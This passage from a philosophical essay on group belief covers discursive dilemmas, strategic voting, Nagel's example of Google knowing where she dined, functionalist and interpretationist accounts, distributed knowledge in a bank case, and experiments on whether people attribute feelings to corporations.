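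The panel could instead give up completeness and adopt only claims with very wide support. Suppose the group votes on k claims, counting each claim and its negation as one. List proved that the group's views will be consistent if it accepts only claims that more than (k − 1)/k of the members support. For p, q and p ∧ q, k is 3, so a claim needs more than two thirds of the votes. Fewer than a third of the members then reject any one claim that the group accepts, so at least one member accepts all of them. The group's views are consistent because hers are. But the group may have very few views. In a panel of three, a claim would need everyone's vote, and the tenure panel would have no opinion on any of its questions.

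List and Pettit dismiss letting a group contradict itself or refuse to draw conclusions from its own views, because either would make it hard for the group to act on what it thinks. They are more sympathetic to relaxing systematicity, which they admit is a demanding condition. The group would then settle some questions first and use those answers to decide the rest.

Under the premise-based procedure, the panel votes on p and on q and deduces its conclusion from the results. It therefore judges that the candidate's teaching and research are both good enough, although only member 1 believes this. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the panel votes only on "p and q", and rejects it. Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, points out that this can leave the group's view of the premises undecided. To be consistent, the panel must reject at least one of p and q, but its vote on the conclusion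 does not determine which, so the panel could not tell a rejected candidate whether to improve her teaching or her research.

Pettit has also defended a more flexible procedure. The members take a vote, see that the majorities conflict, and discuss which judgement the panel should give up. They may keep the premises and accept the conclusion, or decide that the conclusion is so implausible that one of the premises must be wrong.

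The premise-based procedure works only if the group agrees on which claims are the premises. The tenure panel can rely on the university's rules for this, but other groups may have no such rules. List and Pettit note that one person may treat a claim as a premise while another treats it as a conclusion. For example, a member who is certain that the candidate doesn't deserve tenure may take that as evidence that her research can't be as good as it looks.

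### A conclusion that nobody believes

Now suppose the university also requires good service to the department, and each member thinks the candidate fails a different requirement.

| | Teaching | Research | Service | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Member 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Premise-based result | yes | yes | yes | yes |

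The panel concludes that the candidate meets every standard, although all three members believe that she doesn't. List and Pettit describe a similar case, in which the workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Suppose there are three workers and each doubts a different one of these points. All of them will then oppose giving up the pay rise, but if they vote on the points one by one, the company will give it up.

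If the tenure panel believes its conclusion, correlativism is false. On the simple summative account and Lackey's Group Agent Account, the panel does not believe the conclusion, because no member does. On the joint-acceptance account, the panel believes it if the members have jointly committed to upholding whatever the procedure yields, much as a group can commit itself to its leader's declarations. De Ridder's stricter version could allow this too, since each member may think that voting on each standard is generally reliable but went wrong this time. For a functionalist or an interpretationist, whether the panel believes its conclusion depends on what the panel does with it. None of these accounts requires the panel to have experiences of its own.

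### How the members' views fix the panel's view

When a pollster reports what a majority thinks about a claim, the members' views on that claim determine the result. List calls this propositionwise supervenience. One thing supervenes on another if the first can't differ unless the second does. The premise-based procedure doesn't have this property. In the panel judging only teaching and research, the members' opinions on "p and q" were yes, no and no, and the panel's conclusion was yes. Suppose that in another panel member 1 again accepts both claims, while members 2 and 3 both think the teaching is good enough and the research is not. Their opinions on "p and q" are also yes, no and no, but this panel rejects q by two votes to one and therefore rejects "p and q".

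The members of the two panels have the same opinions about the conclusion but different opinions about the premises, so the panels reach opposite conclusions. Every member's opinion on every claim, together with the procedure, determines the panel's view. List calls this holistic supervenience and compares it to the way a person's mental states depend on her brain without being the states of any particular group of neurons.

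List and Pettit think this supports genuine group attitudes. They argue that an agent needs reasonably coherent beliefs to pursue its goals. In general, a group can't have reliably coherent beliefs on linked questions if its view on each claim depends only on the members' views on that claim. A group that acts as an agent must therefore sometimes hold views that most of its members reject. As Moen summarises the argument, these views don't belong to the individual members, so we must attribute them to the group.

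*How to Be a Redundant Realist (2012)* objects that this reasoning is invalid. It grants for the sake of argument that a group must often believe what few members believe, and that its belief on one claim may depend on the members' attitudes to others. But it denies that facts about the group are therefore hard to reduce to facts about individuals, or impossible to predict from them. The tenure panel supports the objection, since anyone with the ballot papers and the rules can work out the panel's conclusion. The calculation uses more than one column of the table, but everything in the table is about individuals.

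However, correlativism doesn't depend on whether group beliefs are reducible in this sense. If the panel believes that the candidate meets all three standards, it believes something that no member believes, even if the ballot papers fully explain why. A critic could reject List and Pettit's claim that group agents are irreducible and still accept a non-summative account of group belief.

### A belief or just a result?

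A summativist can reply that the panel doesn't believe its conclusion, and that the members merely accept it because the rules require them to. A spreadsheet could derive the same result from the votes, and nobody would say that the spreadsheet had an opinion of the candidate. List himself says that procedures like this one may produce attitudes that a group could rationally endorse if it were an agent, which leaves open whether a given group is one.

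People also acquire beliefs by drawing conclusions from what they already believe, so the fact that the panel derives its conclusion by logic is a weak objection. But a person who reaches an incredible conclusion may reconsider a premise. A panel that has to follow the premise-based procedure can't do this, even when every member thinks the conclusion is false. Pettit's flexible procedure lets the panel reconsider, which makes its reasoning look more like a person's and less mechanical.

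Pettit's main reply concerns what groups do over time. He imagines a political party that decides by majority vote in March not to raise taxes, and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on other things. If it means to balance its budget, the two earlier decisions commit it to saying no. But the members may be divided like this:

| | Raise taxes? | Spend more on defence? | Spend more elsewhere? |
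|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | no | yes | no |
| Member B | no | no | yes |
| Member C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

Each member has a workable budget in mind, but the majority votes together do not produce one. Pettit thinks the party would become a laughing stock if it followed the majority each time. It can sometimes withdraw a commitment, but nobody would take its commitments seriously if it did so whenever they became inconvenient. Any group with a lasting purpose therefore has a strong reason to let its past judgements limit its later ones. When it does, Pettit argues, it behaves like a subject with beliefs and intentions, and there is no good reason to think that this is only an appearance. He grants that it is an unusual subject, because it has no senses of its own and holds opinions on only a narrow range of topics.

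This reply is stronger for the party than for the tenure panel. If the panel sends its letter and dissolves, it never uses its conclusion again, and calling that conclusion a belief adds little to saying what the panel decided. A standing committee could be more like the department that filed its judgement of Jane Smith for later use. If the committee treated its conclusion as a precedent, and withdrew it on learning that the candidate had invented her data, a functionalist would have fairly good grounds for saying that the committee had believed it, though no member ever did.

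### Voting against one's own opinion

Moen argues that members of groups with linked questions often have a reason to misreport their opinions. In the panel that judges only teaching and research, for example, member 2 might care mostly about keeping the candidate from getting tenure. If everyone votes honestly under the premise-based procedure, she gets it. But if member 2 says that her teaching is poor when he thinks it is good, the vote on teaching goes two to one against her and she is rejected. Member 3 can also block her by voting dishonestly on research. If both do so, the panel finds her inadequate on both counts, although a majority of its members thinks well of her teaching and a majority thinks well of her research.

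Moen argues that such votes threaten the claim that the group is an agent at all. He takes List and Pettit to be interpretationists about agency, for whom an agent must form its beliefs in response to the facts, as far as it can. An observer who treated the panel as a single agent studying the candidate's file would be baffled by its view of her teaching, while one who knew what member 2 wanted could explain it easily. Moen concludes that treating groups as agents is a reliable way to predict their behavior only in ideal circumstances.

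Suppose the university then asks the same panel whether the candidate should win a teaching prize. If the panel believed her teaching was poor, we would expect it to say no. But member 2 has already kept her from tenure and may now be happy to praise her lectures, so the panel could easily say yes. Its earlier judgement would then look less like a belief than a position taken for the sake of the tenure decision.

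Changing the procedure can discourage dishonest voting. If the panel votes only on whether the candidate meets both standards, a member who wants to deny her tenure can do no better than vote honestly against her. But the panel would once again have no settled view of her teaching or research. List mentions that groups can also discourage lying about numerical ratings by adopting the median, the rating in the middle. If three members rate her research at 4, 6 and 9 out of 10, the group's rating is 6, and the most enthusiastic member can't raise it by saying 10. This protects against members who want to move the rating towards their own opinion, but it doesn't stop someone from giving a low mark for teaching to affect a decision about tenure.

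A defender of group belief can say that dishonest votes sometimes give groups bad beliefs, and that a member who cares about the panel's reasons as well as its decision has no motive to vote dishonestly. People also deceive themselves about matters in which they have a stake, and we still think they have beliefs. Moen anticipates this comparison and argues that only groups consist of several agents, so what the members want can better explain what a group does. This seems right about the panel's view of the candidate's teaching. But a member has an incentive to lie only when he cares more about the conclusion than about the premises and thinks his vote might matter. Moen has identified when a group's stated view is suspect, and those circumstances don't arise in a panel whose members vote honestly.

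### Convenient beliefs for a tobacco company

Lackey objects that premise-based procedures would let a company such as Philip Morris manufacture the beliefs it wants. As Graf (2021) explains in another review of *The Epistemology of Groups*, each member could believe that smoking is dangerous for one reason or another while the company maintained that it was not. A board of three directors could reach this result in the same way as the tenure panel with three standards. Suppose one director thinks that smoking causes cancer but not heart disease or addiction, another thinks that it causes only heart disease, and the third only addiction. The board votes on each danger, rejects each by two votes to one, and concludes that smoking causes none of them, even though every director believes that smoking is dangerous.

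This board can't avoid lying as easily as a board that just agrees on an official position. The directors in Lackey's original example accept all the evidence against smoking, so an honest vote on the premises would give the company the belief that smoking is dangerous. To reach the convenient conclusion, they would have to vote dishonestly or find new directors with the right combination of opinions. Dishonest votes don't have to count, because we can define the premise-based account by what the members believe about the premises, not what they say at the meeting.

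The charge is harder to answer if the directors can choose the procedure after learning what everyone thinks. In the example, the directors vote unanimously that smoking is dangerous, but separate votes on cancer, heart disease and addiction yield the answer the company wants. If the board can pick whichever method suits it, it can again adopt a belief at will. Dunn's reply about charters covers this case only if the company fixed its procedure and list of premises before anyone knew how the votes would go. Even then, a functionalist would give more weight to how the company acted in private than to the result of the vote.

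## A search company whose software records where you had dinner

If a group's belief depends on how the group uses information, a company could believe something that nobody in it has ever thought about. Nagel gives an example from a conference she attended. On the first evening she searched for a restaurant in Google's browser, read some reviews and followed Google Maps to the door. About 90 minutes later, she used Maps again to get back to her hotel. She thinks Google knows where she had dinner. Google has treated her differently since, although she dealt with none of its staff and is sure that none of them has looked at her data. She believes that looking at it would break the company's privacy rules.

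Nagel contrasts this with paying cash for a coffee at the hotel's Starbucks. An employee did see her there. But the barista has probably forgotten her, and her purchase won't change anything at that outlet or in the chain. Nagel wouldn't say that Starbucks knows she had coffee there.

Most philosophers think that knowing something involves believing it, so if Nagel is right, Google also believes that she ate at the restaurant. She might be speaking loosely, though, as people do when they say that a thermostat knows the room is cold.

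### Looking for a member who believes it

If no employee believes you had dinner there, correlativism implies that Google doesn't believe it either. Weighting the members or counting only the operative ones makes no difference, because none of them has the belief. A summativist would say that Google has data about the dinner but no belief about it. That isn't absurd, since a library can contain the dates of battles without believing anything about them.

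Gilbert allows a group to believe what no member believes, but its members must have expressed readiness to let the claim stand as the group's view, and nobody at Google has heard of this dinner. A defender might reply that Google's employees have agreed to uphold whatever Maps records, as people can agree to uphold whatever their leader declares. But those people can uphold the leader's views because she tells them what they are, and Google's employees aren't told where Nagel ate. If an engineer met Nagel and guessed aloud that she ate at her hotel, his colleagues couldn't accuse him of going back on a commitment, and any colleague who knew enough to correct him would have broken the privacy rules.

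Nagel also suggests counting systems such as Maps as operative members. A summativist could then say that Google believes she ate at the restaurant because Maps believes it. On Lackey's account, Maps would have to be almost the only operative member on such questions, and on weighted summativism its opinion would need nearly all the weight. Either might fairly describe the company if no employee ever overrules Maps about where a customer was.

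But the summativist would also have to explain what it is for Maps to believe something. The obvious answer is the functionalist one, that Maps has a state that responds to evidence and guides what it does. A summativist who accepts this account for Maps needs a reason not to apply it directly to Google. One reason might be that a record that affects only Maps could be a belief of Maps without being a belief of the company, just as an employee can know something that her employer doesn't. Counting software as a member helps the joint-acceptance account less, because Maps would also have to express readiness and owe something to the other members.

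### What a functionalist looks for

Functionalists classify mental states by their causes and effects, whatever the states are made of. Pain, for example, is a state that injury typically causes and that typically makes someone wince, want it to stop and believe that she is in pain. Similarly, signs of rain tend to produce the belief that it is raining. This belief tends to produce the belief that the washing will get wet, and it leads someone to bring the washing in if she wants it dry.

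Applied to groups, the account is roughly that a group believes that p if and only if it has a state that meets three conditions:

1. Evidence: signs that p is true tend to bring the state about, and signs that p is false tend to remove it.
2. Inference: together with the group's other beliefs, the state tends to produce further beliefs that p supports and to unsettle beliefs that conflict with p.
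3. Action: together with the group's goals, the state tends to produce actions that would serve those goals if p were true.

These conditions use the words "belief" and "goal", which looks circular. Functionalists usually reply by defining all the states at once. They write down how beliefs, goals and perceptions are supposed to interact, then replace each name with a variable. For the washing, a small piece of the result would be:

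∃x ∃y (signs of rain tend to cause x, and x and y together tend to cause someone to bring in the washing)

Here ∃ means "there is". Whatever plays the part of x in the complete pattern is the belief that it is raining, and whatever plays the part of y is the desire for dry washing. So nothing can have a belief without also having goals and other beliefs that interact with it.

The dinner record seems to meet the evidence condition, at least partly. The search, the directions, the long stop and the journey back all suggest that Nagel ate at the restaurant, and they produced the record. It is harder to say whether contrary evidence would remove it. Suppose she reported that she had left her phone under a table and eaten elsewhere. The record behaves like a belief if Google would then correct it, but it would be more like the rings of a tree if nothing could change it. Ludwig points out in *Is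 Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* that the rings carry information about the tree's age but don't represent it, because a state that represents something must be able to get it wrong.

It is also unclear what the record is about. As Nagel says, Google didn't see her put a fork in her mouth, so perhaps it recorded only that a phone was at a certain address. A functionalist would settle this by looking at how Google uses the record. It works as a belief that she ate there if it leads Google to ask her about the food or recommend similar restaurants, but it is about the phone if Google uses it only to estimate how busy the street is.

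Nagel thinks Google may already know where she will have dinner tomorrow, and perhaps with whom, by inference from her browsing, her calendar and possibly her companions' calendars. The record of one dinner could feed into such predictions. But if her calendar put her across town at the same hour, some part of Google would also have to be able to compare the two entries. Otherwise two parts of the company would hold incompatible information, and it would be hard to say what the company believed. It is unclear from Nagel's story how well Google's systems are connected in this way.

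The action condition is the easiest for Google to meet. According to Nagel, Google watches whether people follow its recommendations and adjusts its search results to steer them better. Knowing where she ate helps it do that. Starbucks fails this condition, because nothing it does later depends on her coffee.

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, adds that an agent must be able to pursue its goals flexibly in different circumstances, guided by how it represents each of them. The record would be weak evidence of belief if its only effect were an automatic message asking Nagel to rate her meal. It would be much stronger evidence if it affected her search results in one city and her directions in another, and stopped affecting either when she became a vegetarian. On Nagel's description, a functionalist has fairly good grounds for saying that Google believes she ate at the restaurant,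 even if nobody feels anything. Whether a state can do all this without experience and still be a belief is a further question.

### Predicting the company from outside

Deborah Tollefsen's interpretationism starts with the people who want to explain and predict what a group does. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes three ways to predict something's behaviour. We can use physics, as when we work out a diver's path from her mass and the force of gravity. We can use the thing's design, as when we expect a toaster to toast bread. Or we can take what Dennett calls the intentional stance. We assume the thing is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict it will act accordingly.

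We could take this stance towards a toaster by supposing that it wants to make toast and believes that ninety seconds of heat will do it. But we could already predict everything this would tell us from the toaster's design, so the toaster has no beliefs. Physics and design are little use for predicting what people will do, whereas the intentional stance works very well. Tollefsen thinks it works for some organisations too.

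It works quite well for Google. Someone who has never seen its software can reason that a company with access to Nagel's searches and movements ought to believe that she ate at the restaurant, and that if it wants her to keep using its services, it will probably recommend similar places. One of Google's engineers might be able to predict the same thing from the design, as with the toaster, without mentioning beliefs. An interpretationist therefore has to say whose predictions count. She could answer that the pattern is there for anyone to use, just as a woman's beliefs wouldn't vanish if a neuroscientist learned to predict her behaviour from her brain.

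Interpretationists and functionalists agree in ordinary cases, because a state that functions as a belief makes a group's behaviour predictable. They can disagree when different inner workings could produce the same behaviour. An imaginary company might have prepared, before it opened, an enormous list pairing every possible customer history with a response. It would treat Nagel just as Google does, so an interpretationist would have the same reason to ascribe beliefs to it. A functionalist would object that the company has no separate state about her dinner that combines with other states, only a single row for her entire history.

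The accounts can also disagree about groups with the same members. Suppose the Food Committee has resolved that faculty members drink too much coffee, and the Library Committee has resolved that they don't. The minutes recording both resolutions are locked away, and neither committee has acted yet. An onlooker sees the same people behaving in the same way, and has no basis for ascribing different beliefs to the committees. A functionalist would say the committees already believe different things, because each resolution would guide its own committee's later decisions. An interpretationist can reply that anyone who read the minutes would predict those decisions correctly. But then the ascription depends on how each committee is organised, which makes her view much closer to functionalism.

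### Beliefs should fit the world

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is supposed to get the world to match it. If someone wants the fridge to be full and finds it empty, she has a reason to go shopping but not to stop wanting it full. Some philosophers mean the distinction only as a rule about how people should respond to a mismatch. Others think it describes how people actually respond, since they tend to lose a belief when they see that it is false. People keep some beliefs against all the evidence, so the descriptive version is plausible only for a believer's beliefs as a whole.

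Lackey uses this distinction against the joint-acceptance account. When the directors of Philip Morris agree on the official position that smoking is safe, they are responding to what they want to be true, so the company's position has more in common with a desire than with a belief. Jessica Brown accepts that group beliefs need the right direction of fit, but argues that summative accounts, including Lackey's, can't ensure it either. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

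1. A group with beliefs must have beliefs that mostly respond to the group's evidence.
2. On a summative account, the group's belief changes only when enough of its members change their minds.
3. Members respond to their own evidence, which may point in a different direction from the group's.
4. So nothing in a summative account ensures that a group's beliefs respond to its evidence.

Whether members' evidence can support a different conclusion from the group's depends on what counts as the group's evidence. On a pooled view, the group has whatever evidence any member has. Brown imagines a department whose members all believe that Dr X will be the next chair, because it is her turn and she is competent. Then the principal tells Dr X privately that she will be doing another job. On the pooled view, the department now has this evidence. But everyone except Dr X still believes that she will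 be chair, so on the simple summative account the department still believes it too.

On a shared view, a group's evidence is the evidence that most of its members have. In Brown's example, ten detectives are investigating a murder committed at 11 a.m. at Edinburgh's Waverley station. They all know that a local criminal, Bill, has confessed and his fingerprints are on the victim's wallet. Five other facts concern when and where the murder happened, where Bill was at 10.25, the local train timetable, a late express, and its effect on the local trains. Each of these five is unknown to a different pair of detectives, so no detective knows them all. But at least eight of the ten know each fact, so the team has all the facts as evidence. Brown says that the facts together prove Bill could not have reached the station in time. Everyone on the team still reasonably believes that he did it.

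This doesn't quite follow from the timetable. Bill was in Inverkeithing, ten minutes away by train, and the local trains were running half an hour late, so a train due to leave at 10.00 would have left at 10.30 and reached Waverley by 10.40. It would follow if the local trains were cancelled and no other route was quick enough.

Lackey requires the members' reasons to be compatible, but this doesn't remove the problem. In one of her examples, 100 museum guards all believe that a thief was a man. Twenty believe it because they think he came out of the men's bathroom, twenty because they think he had a goatee, and three other groups of twenty each have a different reason. These reasons are compatible, so on her account the guards believe as a group that the thief was a man. But each group of twenty has evidence against another group's reason. For instance, some know that the goatee was fake,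 and others that the bathroom was for families. If the guards shared all their evidence, they would have no reason left to think the thief was a man. Lackey can reply that the guards' belief is unjustified but still a belief. That is a fair reply about one belief, but Brown objects that nothing in the account makes such cases exceptional.

A summativist can also question whether the department has the principal's remark as evidence while Dr X keeps it to herself. In *Group Belief for a Reason*, Brown (2022) herself questions whether a member's evidence becomes the group's when the member keeps it private or when it has nothing to do with the group's interests. The detectives are a harder case for a summativist, but she could count only evidence that members have shared with one another. The team would then have little evidence except the confession and the fingerprints, and its belief would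 fit them. But the group's evidence would then depend on what its members share, not just on what they know, and the summativist would have to explain why the group's beliefs don't also depend on what members share.

Individuals also fail to connect things they know. Brown answers that they usually have an excuse, because there is too much evidence or the inference is too difficult, whereas the department has only two simple facts to connect. But someone can agree to lunch on Tuesday even though she knows she has a dental appointment then, and both of those facts are simple. She would correct the mistake if someone reminded her, as the department would if Dr X spoke up, so the difference between individuals and groups here seems to be one of degree.

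Functionalism gives the same verdict on the department. If Dr X says nothing, the department will go on preparing for her to take over, so a functionalist would say that it still believes she will be chair. For a functionalist, the principal's remark is not yet part of the group's evidence, so the belief doesn't conflict with that evidence. Some of the trouble Brown finds in summative accounts therefore comes from the accounts of evidence she pairs them with. She has a stronger case when she says that functionalism makes responsiveness part of what a belief is, and that interpretationism does much the same by assuming that believers are rational.

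Brown's 2022 paper also gives a way to identify the evidence behind a group's belief. Suppose 60 of a museum's 100 guards believe that a colleague is planning a theft. Twenty suspect Albert, twenty Bernard and twenty Cecil. The museum then learns that Albert was planning a surprise birthday party. Whether this undermines the group's belief depends on what the belief was based on. Brown treats whether the group would still have held the belief without a given reason as fallible evidence of whether the belief was based on that reason. The same test applies to Google. If Google would still have a record of Nagel's dinner without the location data, the record is probably based at least partly on her search and her request for directions.

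Brown defends a wider version of the view in *Groups as epistemic and moral agents* (2024), which extends non-summative functionalism to a group's evidence, knowledge, justification and motives, and to blameless ignorance. Brown argues that accepting one of these positions gives us a reason to accept the rest. This makes it harder to object to her account of belief by keeping a summative account of evidence. It doesn't show that the positions are right, because a summativist could also assemble a consistent set. Brown also explains that the question matters because, for example, people judging a government's response to the coronavirus want to know what it knew at each stage of the pandemic.

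### A bank that knew the sum of what its employees knew

Courts sometimes have to decide what an organisation knew, and they can do so by adding up what its employees knew. In a much-discussed example, *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. American banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with one sum of more than $10,000. The bank recorded each cheque separately and filed no reports on these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

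The jury could convict only if the bank had wilfully failed to report, which required it to know about the duty. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank knew whatever any employee knew in the course of their job. She added that they should consider the bank as an institution, and that "its knowledge is the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, then the bank knew all of it.

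The bank objected that this encouraged the jury to convict it merely for poor internal communications. The First Circuit rejected the objection, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their employees, so a company can't plead innocence on the ground that no single employee knew all the facts.

Logicians call this kind of knowledge distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of whatever follows from everything its members know when we pool it. If Kᵢ is the set of claims that member i knows, then a group of n members has distributed knowledge that p if and only if

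K₁ ∪ K₂ ∪ … ∪ Kₙ ⊨ p

The symbol ∪ combines the sets, and ⊨ means that p follows logically from the combined set. Suppose one teller knows that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Another knows that a transaction means handing over cash, and a third knows that the number of cheques makes no difference. Together they have distributed knowledge that the bank must report withdrawals like McDonough's, even if they have never discussed it.

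We can't define distributed belief in the same way. People only know things that are true, so their pooled knowledge can't contain a contradiction. But if one member believes p and another believes p is false, their pooled beliefs contradict each other. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the group would believe every claim.

Even distributed knowledge is a poor guide to what a group will do. Mathematicians who know a set of axioms have distributed knowledge of everything that follows from them, including theorems that nobody has proved. Brown's detectives, with the trains cancelled, have distributed knowledge that Bill is innocent but may still arrest him. If the team believed he was innocent, we would expect it to look for someone else. Three tellers who never talk to one another leave the bank acting exactly like one that has never heard of the rule. For a functionalist,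 the bank is only in a good position to find out about the rule until the tellers' information is combined in a state that affects what the bank does, such as an instruction in the branch manual or a warning on the teller's screen.

A group can bring its evidence together without any one person knowing all of it. Brown discusses the classification of finite simple groups, a mathematical theorem that more than a hundred people worked on, mainly between 1961 and 1981. The proof takes up an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 pages, and nobody could check all of it. But specialists understood the separate parts, so one of them would probably have noticed a serious error. The community's confidence could therefore respond to evidence that nobody had seen in full. Brown adds that a group can also use computers to combine its evidence, which is roughly what Google does with Nagel's search and her movements.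 By contrast, the bank in the judge's hypothetical had the cheques and the rule, but nothing in the bank connected them.

In the actual case, some employees did know that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. Simona Wong, a former teller, testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, had told her so. According to Wong, Murphy once deliberately chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". So even on correlativism the bank may have known about its duty, and the court's approval of pooling matters mostly for cases in which no employee knows enough. The judge also allowed the jury to find that the bank had acted wilfully if it had been flagrantly indifferent to its obligations. A functionalist could use that idea to hold a badly organised bank responsible without claiming that it knew what none of its employees had worked out.

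### Is this too generous?

If a state needs only the right causes and effects to be a belief, many simple things might have beliefs. Pettit thinks it implausible to call a sunflower an agent for turning to face the sun, because it adjusts to so little. But he accepts that a simple robot that sets bottles and cups upright on a table is an agent. The robot has sensors, adjusts its grip to objects of different sizes and shapes, and can make mistakes in bad light. A functionalist should probably accept that it has something like a belief that a bottle is lying on its side. This is a fairly modest claim, because the belief has very few connections to anything else, and the robot has no beliefs about, for example, who knocked the bottle over.

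The account excludes more groups of people than the objection suggests. In another of Pettit's examples, people on a beach form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together successfully, but the group has no settled way of pursuing its goals when circumstances change. To say what it would have done on a crumbling cliff, we could only guess what such helpful individuals would have come up with. A company or a church has procedures that at least partly settle what it would do in new circumstances.

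A more specific worry is that only Google's computers have the belief, and Google merely owns them. A man doesn't believe there is a thief in his house just because his burglar alarm detects one. But if he sleeps through the alarm, he does nothing about the thief, whereas the record changes how Google deals with Nagel. Pettit also requires the members of a group agent to go along intentionally with their roles, but Google's employees can do that without knowing what its software has recorded about any particular customer. The worry would be justified if the record stayed inside one program and affected nothing else the company did.

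The idea that Google has beliefs may also seem strange because people learned to attribute beliefs by dealing with other people. Nagel suggests that humans evolved this ability for understanding individuals who think roughly as they do, and she is unsure how well it works for a company like Google. That is a reason to be equally cautious about the intuition that Google can't have beliefs and her own intuition that it knows where she ate.

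### Who does the thinking?

Ludwig argues that when people describe a group as thinking, individuals are doing all the thinking. He grants that functionalism makes a group mind possible in principle, but denies that the groups usually offered as examples have one. His main target is a 2010 paper by Theiner, Allen and Goldstone, which discusses the paths people wear across the lawns of a university. Walkers like short routes but also ground that others have already walked on. Under the right conditions, their footsteps produce a network close to the shortest one that connects all the buildings. Finding such a network is a hard mathematical problem, and Theiner, Allen and Goldstone credit the walkers as a group with solving it.

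Ludwig replies that nobody has solved a problem, because solving one involves representing it and trying to solve it. If the university's planners had arranged for the grass to wear and recover at just the right rate, they would have solved the problem. A functionalist can agree with him about the walkers. The trails respond to where people walk and influence where they walk next, but the walkers as a group have no goal that the trails serve. Whatever network of trails had emerged, someone could have named a goal it happened to achieve.

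Another of Ludwig's examples is a team that assembles a radio. Each person remembers some of the steps and knows whom to ask about the rest, so it is tempting to say that the team remembers how to build the radio although no member does. Ludwig thinks that the members' separate memories and their prompting of one another explain everything. He also argues that sentences such as "We solved the crossword" don't refer to an additional agent. With e for an event, the sentence can mean either of two things:

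- separately: (each x of us)(∃e)(x is an agent of e, and e is a solving of the crossword)
- together: (∃e)(each x of us)(x is an agent of e, and e is a solving of the crossword)

On the first reading, each of us solved it on our own. On the second, there was one solving event that we all contributed to. The two formulas differ only in the order of "each x of us" and "∃e", and the people are the only agents in either. This is a good answer to anyone who infers a group mind from the fact that groups solve problems. But the functionalist argument about Google depends on what the company's records do, not on how we interpret such sentences.

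The reply about the planners is also weaker for Google. Its engineers' design decisions explain why Google keeps track of restaurant visits at all. But nobody at Google knows where Nagel had dinner, so what the engineers know can't explain why she in particular now sees different recommendations. The radio case is different because every fact the explanation needs is known to at least one member of the group.

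Ludwig also requires that a state represent something in its own right, not because an outside observer has assigned it a meaning. This is harder for Google to meet. A diary entry is about a dinner only because of how people use and understand the words. Perhaps Google's record is about Nagel's dinner only because its engineers decided what such records would stand for. A functionalist can reply that the record's causes and effects determine what it is about. Suppose an engineer had mislabelled the database column "dental appointments". If restaurant visits still produced the entries, and the entries still led Google to recommend restaurants, they would still be records of dinners.

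## A corporation said to believe but not to feel

It is fairly easy to accept that Google knows where Nagel had dinner, but much harder to accept that Google enjoyed finding out. In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz published experiments on whether people generally draw this distinction. Participants read ten sentences about a fictional company, Acme Corp., and rated each from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural").

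In five of the sentences, Acme had a state that philosophers usually think requires no experience, such as believing that its profit margin would soon increase or wanting to change its image. These sentences received average ratings from 5.2 to 6.6. In the other five, Acme had an experience, such as excruciating pain or a vivid mental image of a purple square, and the averages ranged from 2.1 to 4.7. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people who have never studied philosophy have a concept of experience and are unwilling to apply it to groups.

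Knobe and Prinz thought this was because people judge whether something has experiences partly by what it is made of. In another experiment, participants read about a chair that a sorceress had enchanted so that it could think, plan and complain when people ignored its requests. When asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, they gave an average answer of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for Acme. Since a chair looks nothing like a human being, Knobe and Prinz suggested that people are less willing to attribute feelings to Acme because it consists of other agents.

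### Acme cannot smile

Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, object that corporations also behave differently from people. Acme can't laugh or cry, which alone might make it sound odd to say that Acme is experiencing great joy. They repeated the first experiment with 51 students at the University of Pittsburgh and got a similar result, with averages of 1.6 to 4.0 for experiences and 5.6 to 6.5 for the other states. Another 22 students rated sentences about behaviour. Those in which Acme sued a competitor or built a factory scored between 6.2 and 6.7, while those in which it ate a burrito or walked the dog scored between 1.2 and 2.0. Someone with no concept of experience could therefore reject the sentence about joy for the same reason as the one about the burrito. The enchanted chair doesn't rule this out, because people probably expect a magical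 chair to act as if it were happy or sad.

Knobe and Prinz tried to answer this objection in advance. They imagined a department at Microsoft that warned all the others when cash ran low, so that they stopped their projects to reflect on their mistakes. This state would have roughly the causes and effects of depression. Sytsma and Machery reply that few people who read about Acme will imagine it organised like this, and that people also associate depression with headaches and lost sleep, which no company can have.

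Another of Knobe and Prinz's experiments seems to avoid the problem, because it used one company throughout and varied the word "feeling". People gave "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" an average rating of 6.1, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" only 2.8. Sytsma and Machery noticed that only the first sentence specifies what Acme regrets. They moved that detail to the "feeling" sentence, comparing "Acme Corporation regrets" with "Acme Corporation is feeling regret about its recent decision", and did the same with "upset". The versions with "feeling" now scored higher, though neither difference was statistically significant by the usual standard. The table combines the two studies, with asterisks marking Sytsma and Machery's figures.

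| | Specifies what it is about | Does not specify |
|---|---|---|
| Acme regrets | 6.1 | 3.2* |
| Acme is feeling regret | 3.9* | 2.8 |
| Acme is upset | 5.3 | 3.0* |
| Acme is feeling upset | 3.9* | 1.9 |

Sytsma and Machery think the missing detail explains the original result. But when we compare sentences that both include the detail or both omit it, the version with "feeling" scores lower in all four comparisons, which suggests that both the detail and the word "feeling" matter. These comparisons are rough because the two studies had different participants and "Acme Corporation regrets" is hardly a complete English sentence.

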